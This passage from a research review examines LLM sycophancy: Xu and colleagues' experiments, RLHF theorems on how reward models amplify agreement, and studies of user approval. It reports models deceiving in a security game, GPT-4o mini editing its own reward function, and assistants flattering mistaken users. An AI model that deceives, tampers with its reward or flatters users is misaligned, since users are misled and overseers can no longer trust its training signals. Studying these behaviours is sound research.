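The agent switches most in the same quarter as the models did. High switching there is therefore not specific to Berk–Nash theory, since any agent that tends to switch after failure will switch more often when it fails more often.

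In the other quarters, the rule switches too readily. At the median grid point in the top-left quarter, it would agree in more than a fifth of its answers, whereas the models almost never did. It would also switch far too often in both quarters where the models settled. In the bottom-left quarter, it would agree between about 45% and 55% of the time at half of the grid points, a narrower spread than Xu and colleagues describe.

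An agent that switches only after three disapprovals in a row does better. At p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.8, it stays with correction for 155 exchanges on average and with agreement for about 5, so it agrees only 3% of the time and almost never switches. At (0.2, 0.2), it switches in about 21% of exchanges. At (0.8, 0.8), it usually keeps its initial answer for the whole run of 50 exchanges, which would look like lock-in. This agent reproduces the main pattern in all four quarters without any belief about what users want.

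Actual switching rates would help distinguish these explanations. At (0.2, 0.2), a one-parameter agent that kept its whole record and tossed a coin when undecided would switch in about 49% of exchanges, compared with 80% for the simple rule and 21% for the patient one. Xu and colleagues show the rates as box plots and a heat map, but they argue only from the ranking of the quarters.

### The same rewards without the words

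Evidence from a neutral task counts against all three of these agents. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 that they were space explorers looking for gold. In each of 100 rounds, the model chose Planet X or Planet Y, with its earlier choices and results in the prompt. The researchers ran 200 of these sequences for each model and setting.

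When each planet gave a reward 25% of the time, the models rarely switched planets. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of their failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of sequences, the model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. The simple repeat-or-switch rule would have switched in 75% of rounds, a one-parameter agent that treated the planets as opposites in about 42%, and the patient rule in about 18%.

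Xu and colleagues predict endless switching in this situation, but the language models did almost the opposite. Wang and colleagues describe the language models as slow learners that choose almost deterministically. They fitted a statistical model that keeps a separate value for each planet and updates only the value of the planet chosen. This statistical model is similar to the agent with separate estimates, which can get stuck in the same way.

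In another condition, Planet X paid out 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. The models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at a temperature of zero. They also tended to choose X in the first round, before seeing any payouts, so this condition doesn't show whether they would have recovered from a bad start. Xu and colleagues' prompt names AGREE before CORRECT. If their models also favoured whichever option came first, some of the measured agreement might be due to word order. Reversing the order in half of the runs would show whether it was.

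The two experiments differ in their models, instructions and length of history, any of which might explain the difference in switching. The words themselves could also matter, because AGREE and CORRECT are opposites and a model may reasonably infer that users who dislike one will like the other, whereas a failure on Planet X is no evidence about Planet Y.

One could therefore test the one-parameter belief directly by running the same models with the same rewards and history, once with the labels AGREE and CORRECT and once with X and Y. If a model switches after repeated disapproval only when the labels are opposites, it is probably treating disapproval of one answer as evidence for the other. If it behaves the same with both sets of labels, the theorem's central assumption isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

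The invented records in the previous section distinguish the one-parameter agent from one with separate estimates. Changing the order of exchanges within a record would also help distinguish agents that use beliefs from those that follow the repeat-or-switch rules. For example, a model could see the same 20 past exchanges in different orders, with 12 of 16 agreements approved and all 4 corrections approved.

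| Agent | Last three exchanges are rejected agreements | Last three exchanges are approved agreements |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | agrees | agrees |
| Separate estimates | corrects | corrects |
| Repeat-or-switch, simple or patient | corrects | agrees |

The best-fitting θ is 12/20, or 0.6, in either order, so the one-parameter agent agrees. The agent with separate estimates compares 75% with 100% and corrects. Only the rules depend on the order. A model that gave extra weight to recent exchanges would also depend on the order, so researchers would need to test many orders to see how far back the effect goes. This comparison would decide between the explanations, and it needs no training or long runs.

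### What the instruction contributes

Even a clear result in favour of θ would be about models told to seek approval. In Experiment I, a model that chooses AGREE when agreement scores higher is following the prompt. It is also choosing a label in a game rather than telling a real person that the earth is flat. Xu and colleagues call their prompt ostensibly neutral because it doesn't mention a preference for agreement, but an assistant in ordinary use isn't told to maximise a satisfaction score and doesn't see its past scores. A control with the same history and an instruction to answer truthfully would show how much of the effect depends on the stated goal.

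They also don't ask the models to predict approval rates, so no one can make the comparison that Yamin and colleagues make between a model's choices and its predictions.

### Agents told how risky deception is

Experiment II turns the deception model into a security game with the same payoffs as before, so the critical risk is again 0.45. REPORT is the honest action and EXPLOIT is the deceptive one. Xu and colleagues tried 11 true detection rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each rate, they ran 10 sequences of 50 rounds with each of the six models, again with the 10 most recent rounds in view. They measured how often the model chose EXPLOIT in the final 20 rounds.

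The experiments used different prompts to create the theorem's three types of agent. The overconfident agent is a "Red Team hacker" that puts the risk below 10%. The pessimistic agent is a cautious security researcher that puts it above 90%. The conflicted agent should estimate the risk from how often security has caught it, but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

The overconfident agent chose EXPLOIT nearly every time, even when security always caught it, while the pessimistic agent almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. The conflicted agent's deception rate fell as the true risk rose, but often remained above zero at risks well above 0.45. All six models followed this pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety can come from an agent's beliefs rather than its environment, and that restricting those beliefs is a deterministic route to alignment.

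One objection is that the prompts specified what the agents should believe. The overconfident prompt includes the instruction to "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignores its failures is following instructions. The pessimistic prompt also makes safety the agent's highest priority, a goal that would favour REPORT whatever the agent believed about its chances. The roles may matter too, since a hacker presumably exploits systems and a cautious researcher reports problems.

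The experiment shows that a system prompt can outweigh ten consecutive failures in a model's recent history, which matters to developers who write such prompts.

Changing the payoffs could help show whether an agent is acting on its stated belief or playing a role. Suppose the prompt puts the risk of detection at 5% and the penalty rises from 100 points to 10,000. EXPLOIT then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000, or −405. An agent acting on its stated belief would switch to REPORT, while one playing a hacker would keep choosing EXPLOIT. Researchers could also give the pessimistic estimate to the hacker role and the optimistic one to the cautious researcher role.

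The agent's limited view of its history explains the conflicted agent's results more simply than Xu and colleagues' theory does. They say that a standard rational learner would stop deceiving abruptly once the risk passed 0.45, and that the lingering deception confirms their theory. But after ten reports in a row, the agent's visible history contains no deception, and so no detection. Suppose the true risk is 1 and the agent tries EXPLOIT whenever it has no evidence. Security catches it, it reports ten times, the failure drops out of view, and it tries again. It therefore deceives in one round out of eleven, or about 9% of the time. If it could see its full history, it would deceive once and then stop.

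No one appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of either experiment by early October 2026.

### Experiments on trained weights

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much of its lead the model's original answer lost when the sentence was added. In a separate test, they objected after the model had answered.

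Every base model already shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The base models mostly kept a stated answer after a plain objection, but every version with later training showed some tendency to give it up. Xu and colleagues attribute their models' supposed prior in favour of agreement to human feedback and instruction tuning. Yao and colleagues' results support this explanation for giving up an answer after an objection, but suggest that deference to claims in the prompt begins before that training. The flat-earth exchange is closer to this second behaviour.

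Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the assistant models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. A Bayesian learner should need stronger evidence to abandon a firm belief. Yao and colleagues interpret the behaviour as compliance, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every change in context as a belief update. Their tests involve no rewards, so they don't bear directly on the half-way condition.

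McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own high-reward attempts at a series of increasingly serious tasks. When the model could reflect and retry while producing those attempts, two of three training runs led it, in rare cases, to edit its own reward function. It never did so when it had only single attempts. So behaviour that a model finds in context can enter its weights if developers train on the results. The researchers warn that their small budget and single model limit how far these results apply to commercial training.

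*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained the weights of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with rewards meant to reduce sycophancy. One version rewarded only the model's predictions, not its answer. Sycophancy still fell nearly as much as with the full reward. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they suggest that the prompt alone may have discouraged agreement, because it promised a reward for answers that are more common than expected. Each experiment was run only once, so the result may also be noise. Xu and colleagues' experiments also need to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reward.

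None of these studies varies p_S and p_H independently while training a model's weights. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead examines optimisation against reward models trained on comparisons. A training version of Experiment I could start with a model that agrees 90% of the time and reward 60% of its agreements and 80% of its corrections. The average policy-gradient update would make the model correct the user more often, whereas the one-parameter agent would keep agreeing because 90% is above its tipping point of 75%.

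## Reward models trained on human comparisons

So far in this report, a user has judged one answer at a time. Developers who train assistants on human preferences often show a rater two answers to the same prompt instead and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and using reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the language model's answers.

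In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia analyse the last two steps to find when this kind of training makes a model agree with mistaken users more often than before. Their answer does not involve an approval rate of one half or an agent with beliefs about its users.

### From comparisons to scores

In the standard version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the instruction-trained model writes two answers to each prompt and a rater picks one. Developers then usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer y has a score r(y) and

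P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training the reward model finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

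In the two-answer setting, let w be the share of comparisons that agreement wins against correction. The best-fitting difference in scores is then

r_S − r_H = log(w/(1 − w))

which is 0.41 for w = 0.6. If we count a win as an approval, p_S and p_H add up to 1, so the comparison data lie on the line where the one-parameter agent's model is true.

Win rates can't be calculated from separate approval rates, though. The invented users in the first section approve of 70% of agreements and 60% of corrections. Suppose the two judgments are independent, and that a rater who approves of only one answer picks it. Then 28% of raters approve only of the agreement and 18% only of the correction. The other 54% approve of both answers or neither, and could pick either one, so agreement could win between 28% and 82% of the comparisons.

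Only pairs with one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them show which kind raters prefer. If the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, about 32% of random pairs are mixed. If it agrees 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs are mixed. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so this scarcity doesn't affect their theorems, but it could leave a real reward model with a poor estimate of w.

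### The penalty for leaving the starting model

In the last step, developers don't simply maximise the score. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the starting model π₀:

average score − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀)

KL is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measured the misfit of θ, and β is the optimization strength. A large β makes the penalty small. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (They use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so 0.1 in their notation is 10 here.)

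For two answers, let q₀ be the starting model's share of agreement. The slope of the objective with respect to q is

r_S − r_H − (1/β)·[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

Setting it to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) · (w/(1 − w))^β

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of agreement by the odds that agreement wins a comparison, raised to the power β.

The same thing happens with any number of answers. The best policy is

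π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, we take the logarithm of the formula, solve for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

(1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues' method fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum.

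In the table, agreement starts at 20%. The last column shows the average over a set of prompts. Agreement wins 60% of comparisons on 35% of these prompts and 40% of comparisons on the rest.

| β | Agreement wins 60% | Agreement wins 40% | Mixed set of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% | 33% |

Whether training on human feedback increases or reduces sycophancy depends only on whether agreement wins more than half of its comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, also describes Shapira and colleagues' result as showing that the effect can go either way, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

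How much agreement rises depends heavily on β. A 60% win rate at β = 1 raises agreement to 27%, and so does a win rate of only 51% at β = 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns more generally that small errors in the learned scores can cause large changes in the policy.

In the mixed set, raters prefer corrections on nearly two thirds of prompts, and gentle training reduces agreement slightly. Stronger training increases agreement overall, because agreement can fall by at most 20 percentage points on the prompts where raters prefer corrections but can rise by up to 80 on the prompts where they prefer agreement. An assistant can therefore become more sycophantic even when raters prefer corrections on most prompts.

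This optimum is stable. The slope of the objective falls as q rises, so training pushes q back to the optimum from either side. But the optimum is always a mixture. At any finite β, e^(βr) is greater than zero, so an answer that the starting model sometimes gives always keeps some probability. Comparisons can therefore make honesty more or less likely, but not certain. Reducing agreement from 20% to 1% would require corrections to win 96% of comparisons at β = 1, 66% at β = 5 or 58% at β = 10.

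Without the penalty, training would converge on always giving the better answer, as plain policy gradient does. The starting model's initial tendencies affect the outcome here only by scaling the final odds, and there is no threshold beyond which agreement becomes permanent.

### When agreement grows

A real assistant has many ways to agree and many ways to correct, and raters don't like them all equally. Let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreement after training is the average of A·e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the starting share gives Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1:

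change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(βr) than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = q₀(1 − q₀)(m_S − m_H) / Z

where m_S and m_H are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement grows on a prompt exactly when m_S is larger than m_H.

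When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β·q₀(1 − q₀)·(average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

With two answers, w = 0.6 and β = 1, the predicted rise is 6.5 percentage points and the exact rise is 7.3. Theorem 2 extends the condition to a set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and score is positive on average across the prompts, agreement grows for all sufficiently small β.

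Shapira and colleagues say that amplification nearly disappears if the starting model is confident whatever the user believes, because q₀(1 − q₀) is then close to zero. This holds for weak training but can fail for strong training. If agreement starts at 1% and wins 60% of comparisons, it reaches only 1.5% at β = 1, but 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10. A model that almost never agrees with mistaken users may still learn to do so if agreeing earns a higher score and the penalty is light.

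Average scores can also be misleading, because e^(βr) gives the highest scores increasing weight as β grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much more. If one correction in twenty scores 3 and the rest score 0, corrections average only 0.15. Agreement therefore grows at first, but the few high-scoring corrections eventually make up most answers. The second column of the table below shows this case, and the third swaps the scores of agreeing answers and corrections. Agreement again starts at 20%.

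| β | A few excellent corrections | A few excellent agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 15% |
| 2 | 8% | 42% |
| 3 | 1% | 83% |

The third column shows the dangerous case, because a developer's early checks would look reassuring. Corrections would score much higher on average, and a short trial of training would reduce agreement, but longer or stronger training would then make the assistant agree most of the time.

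### How rater bias enters the score

Training can amplify a preference for agreement in the scores, but the preference has to come from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues measure this preference with a rater-bias statistic. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, then average over all such pairs, giving more weight to answers the starting model produces more often.

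Their Theorem 4 assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds for each pair of answers then equal the difference between their scores, so the statistic equals the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If this difference is positive, weak training increases agreement.

The statistic is defined for a single prompt and measures bias towards the user, not towards one side of a debate. It can be positive both for a user who makes a claim and for one who denies it, so balancing a dataset between the two sides wouldn't remove the bias.

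Winning most comparisons isn't enough to make the statistic positive. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth by 99 to 1. It wins 54% of its comparisons overall. Its average log-odds, however, are

0.9 × log(60/40) + 0.1 × log(1/99) = 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.095

so the average score favours correction. If agreement starts at 20% and the ten corrections are equally common, training at β = 1 reduces agreement to about 2%. The tenth correction alone then makes up 92% of all answers. Raters who mildly prefer agreement to an ordinary correction can thus still produce an honest assistant, provided the starting model sometimes writes a correction that they like very much.

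Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if agreement wins nearly every comparison. One loss by about 97.5 to 2.5 is enough to cancel nine wins by 60 to 40. But if the nine wins are by 90 to 10, the odds in the single loss would have to be 387 million to one. Such a case is far-fetched, so the exception matters mainly when the usual preference for agreement is weak.

The result also depends on whether the unusual answer is an agreeing answer or a correction. Their proof uses a few very unpopular agreeing answers rather than one very popular correction. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat every correction by 60 to 40, and the tenth loses to every correction by 99 to 1. The average log-odds are again −0.095, but agreement now rises from 20% to 25% at β = 1 and to 63% at β = 5, because training drops the unpopular answer and keeps the other nine. The average score predicts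 the right direction only below a β of about 0.1, where almost nothing changes. Predicting the result of strong training requires comparing the average weights, m_S and m_H.

### When raters don't fit the formula

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that log-odds add across comparisons. If one answer beats a second by 60 to 40, and the second beats a third by 60 to 40, the first must beat the third by about 69 to 31. With only two answers, there is only one comparison, so the model can match any win rate. With more answers, real raters may break the rule, for example by judging different pairs by different standards.

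The rater-bias statistic and the learned scores can then favor different kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing and two correcting answers. The statistic is clearly positive, at 0.316, but the best-fitting scores are slightly higher on average for the correcting answers.

Their Theorem 5 limits how far apart the two can be. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates for mixed pairs, and suppose that all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

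gap in average score ≥ rater-bias statistic − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

If the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is 0.22. A consistent 60 to 40 preference for agreement has a log-odds of 0.41, which is above 0.22, so the scores are sure to favour agreement. A 55 to 45 preference has a log-odds of only 0.20, so the scores may still favour agreement but are not guaranteed to.

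### Reward tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the scores of three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, favour agreement with the user. They took questions from an existing sycophancy test in which a user either suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first one. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

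For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. The researchers scored all 128 answers with each of three reward models and compared the average scores of the two groups. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user's view had the higher average. This share was similar across reward models and sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

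Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. Random scoring would favour agreement about half the time, so these models do somewhat better than chance at rewarding the truth. But as the mixed set of prompts showed, favouring agreement on about a third of prompts can be enough to increase agreement overall.

The instructions that produced the two groups of answers may also have changed their style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the tilt could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that sycophancy and length are statistically associated in language models' answers, so a reward model that favoured one might favour the other too. Some of the questions are also odd tests of honesty, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

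### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives the effect on agreement:

change in agreement = N·Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking keep much weight.

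Since U depends on an answer's rank, the size of the difference in scores has no effect, whether raters preferred agreement by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. In the two-answer setting, if agreement scores higher, the user sees it whenever at least one of the N answers agrees. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 59% with four answers and 97% with sixteen. If correction scores higher, agreement falls to 0.16% with four answers.

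Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether the measured tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher on average, then had a different language model answer them without telling it to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less often on the others.

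Part of this result follows from the design, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. If it scores agreement higher on a prompt, picking the highest-scoring answer will tend to pick agreement. The result is still informative because the tilt was measured on answers that one model was instructed to give, yet it predicted what happened to ordinary answers from another model. It also suggests that average scores were a good enough guide on these prompts, and that a few extreme scores did not usually cause reversals.

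There is less evidence about training itself. The researchers compared an openly available instruction-trained model with a version trained with proximal policy optimization. The second agreed with mistaken users more often, as one would expect if the tilted prompts outweighed the others. But they tested only one pair of models and didn't vary the human comparisons, the reward model or β while keeping everything else the same.

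### Do better reward models remove the tilt?

Shapira and colleagues chose small reward models so that they could score many answers with little compute, and they note that commercial systems often use much larger ones. They found no improvement with size among the three models they tested. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of which were newer and close to the best on a public ranking.

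The experiment used only multiple-choice questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. The reward model, which is the judge here, therefore has the correct information, as the agent does in the two-answer setting. The researchers then added a suggestion from the user and counted how often the suggested option scored highest.

| Reward model | User's wrong answer scores highest | User's right answer scores highest |
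|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The newer models do better overall, but wrong suggestions from users still affect all of them substantially. Skywork-Llama-8B led the public ranking at the time, yet a user's mistake still reversed which answer it scored higher in almost a third of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always gave the user's suggestion the highest score when it was right, but also did so more than half the time when it was wrong. Developers who looked only at accuracy on neutral questions would miss this.

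These percentages are based only on rankings, which determine the result of best-of-N selection. Calculating how much agreement would grow in training at a given β also requires the gaps between scores. The questions tested have known answers, so developers could replace the reward model with a program that checks them. A program can't check advice or contested opinions this way, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover most tasks of that kind.

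Shapira and colleagues' theorems about training all assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. In practice, a reward model may misjudge unusual answers, and a policy under strong optimization may exploit those errors. Agreement could then grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to what raters prefer.

If the ideal case is a good approximation, the reward model reproduces its raters' preferences faithfully, and a more faithful one would still reproduce their bias. Shapira and colleagues take this as support for feedback from explicit rules or other AI systems, but that may not be enough to remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, a Google language model, compare answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted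 a reward model that scores answers as a weighted sum of listed traits, and the weight on sycophancy was positive.

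## What determines how often users approve of agreement and of correction

If a reward model accurately reproduces its raters' preferences, the outcome of training depends on those preferences. The evidence about them is patchy. Researchers have mostly collected pairwise comparisons or ratings on a scale, and none of the studies below reports p_S and p_H for users with a mistaken factual belief. The studies do show that both numbers depend on who judges the answer and whether that person can find out the truth.

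### Raters who compare two answers

In a 2023 study, Anthropic researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points.

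To test responses to mistaken users, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that agreed with each one to a correction. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction only contradicted the user. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the agreeing answer still did so 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. So p_H depends on how the assistant writes its corrections as well as on the users. The setup favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers chose each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

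Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. Someone who doesn't believe the earth is flat probably accepts a correction of that belief more readily than a user who does, so these choices may overstate how often real users would prefer corrections.

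*From Preference Data to Personalization* covers three datasets, including HH-RLHF. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset and judges | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
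| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this preference is harmless because users are often right. The datasets differ most where users are wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals and relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

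The researchers suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter picks the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. That seems plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judge. Chatbot Arena, where mistaken agreement does best, is also the closest of the three to the flat-earth exchange, since its voters wrote the prompts themselves.

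### Users who rate one answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the two-answer setting than studies of paired answers are, because each participant judged only one kind of answer. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their lives over eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

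Participants who got endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Two other experiments gave similar results. In these, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where an online community had blamed the person in their position. These conflicts have no factual answer, so disapproval is only a rough stand-in for correction.

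In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that endorsement raised rated quality in the live chat by 9% compared with disapproval. The increase was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, which implies averages of about 5.1 for disapproval and 5.6 for endorsement. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, we can estimate how many participants would have approved if they could only answer yes or no.

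| Rating needed for a "yes" | p_S | p_H | Quarter of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 87% | 79% | top right |
| Above 5.5 | 52% | 39% | bottom right |
| Above 6 | 38% | 26% | bottom left |

The one-parameter agent could settle on either answer in the first row, would always agree in the second, and would keep switching in the third, even though the participants' opinions are the same in all three. A button marked "excellent" could therefore train different behaviour from one marked "acceptable". No cut-off puts these participants in the top-left quarter, where honesty is guaranteed, because they like endorsement better than correction.

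Participants don't seem to have recognised the sycophantic model's answers as flattery. They often described the model as objective, fair or honest, and Fortune (2026) reported that they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers about equally objective.

The preference for agreement may be weaker when the subject is less personal. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 machine learning novices to debug two models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. Participants performed significantly worse with the agreeing chatbot but rated both about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

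Equal ratings would put these users near the diagonal, where agreement and correction earn the same approval. With only 24 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The correcting chatbot was also tactful, and a blunter one might have scored worse. In the researchers' example, the chatbot calls the user's suggestion a great idea before correcting it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

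OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly on user approval, and finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. By the company's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published days after the GPT‑4o update, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

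Training can come to reward agreement over honesty without anyone intending it. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a primary signal, which scores honest answers 0.1 higher than agreement, and users' thumbs ratings, which score agreement 0.2 higher. Agreement earns more overall once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the weight, even though the primary signal still favours honesty by the same amount.

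Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the company's launch checks tested for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that real users can approve of a model that agrees too much, at least for a few days. It doesn't give p_S or p_H, because OpenAI published no approval rates for agreement and correction. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including memory and the freshness of the data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

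Thumbs have another problem as a measure of approval, which is that most people presumably don't click. Take the invented users from the first section, who approve of 70% of agreements and 60% of corrections, and suppose displeased users are twice as likely to click as pleased ones. Among the clicks, the approval rates are then

agreement: 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.54

correction: 0.6/(0.6 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.43

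The order is the same, so an agent with separate estimates is unaffected. But the one-parameter agent will now always agree, whereas it could have settled on either answer if everyone had clicked. Its behavior therefore depends on which users click as well as on what users think.

### Why a rational user may approve of agreement

Users may approve of agreement even when they care only about accuracy and not about having their vanity flattered. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and asks an adviser about it. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing, and so right half the time.

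She expects a perfect adviser to agree with her 80% of the time, because that is how often she expects to be right. A guesser would agree half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is perfect becomes

after agreement: (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

after correction: (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

Users think better of an adviser who agrees with them, and this inference is sound. The effect is stronger the more certain the user is. A user who is 95% confident in her own answer should put the chance that the adviser is reliable at 66% after agreement and 9% after correction. At 50% confidence, she learns nothing about the adviser from either response.

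The correction lowers her confidence in the claim from 80% to 57%, so she still thinks the adviser is more likely wrong than right. She would side with the adviser only if its overall accuracy, 75% in this example, were higher than her initial confidence. A well-founded reputation for accuracy should therefore raise p_H, although people who are almost certain of something false will be the last to benefit.

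The economist Canice Prendergast studied this problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which considers workers whose managers judge their findings by comparing them with the managers' own. A worker who can guess what the manager has found has a reason to report something similar, even if the worker's own evidence suggests something else.

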